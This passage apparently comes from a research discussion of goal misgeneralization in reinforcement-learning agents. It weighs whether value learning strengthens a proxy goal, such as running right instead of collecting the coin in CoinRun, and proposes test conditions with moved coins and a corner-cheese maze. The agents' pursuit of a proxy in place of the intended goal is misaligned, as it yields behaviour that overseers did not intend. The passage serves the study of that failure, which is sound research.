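The third result seems most likely in CoinRun, where running right requires little from the encoder. If all the agents ignore the coin when it never moves, that condition alone cannot show whether value learning strengthens the proxy, so the condition with a few moved coins is essential. The experimenters should also repeat the test in the maze with cheese in the corner. There the actor needs to know its position to follow the proxy, so features learned from value targets are more likely to make a difference.
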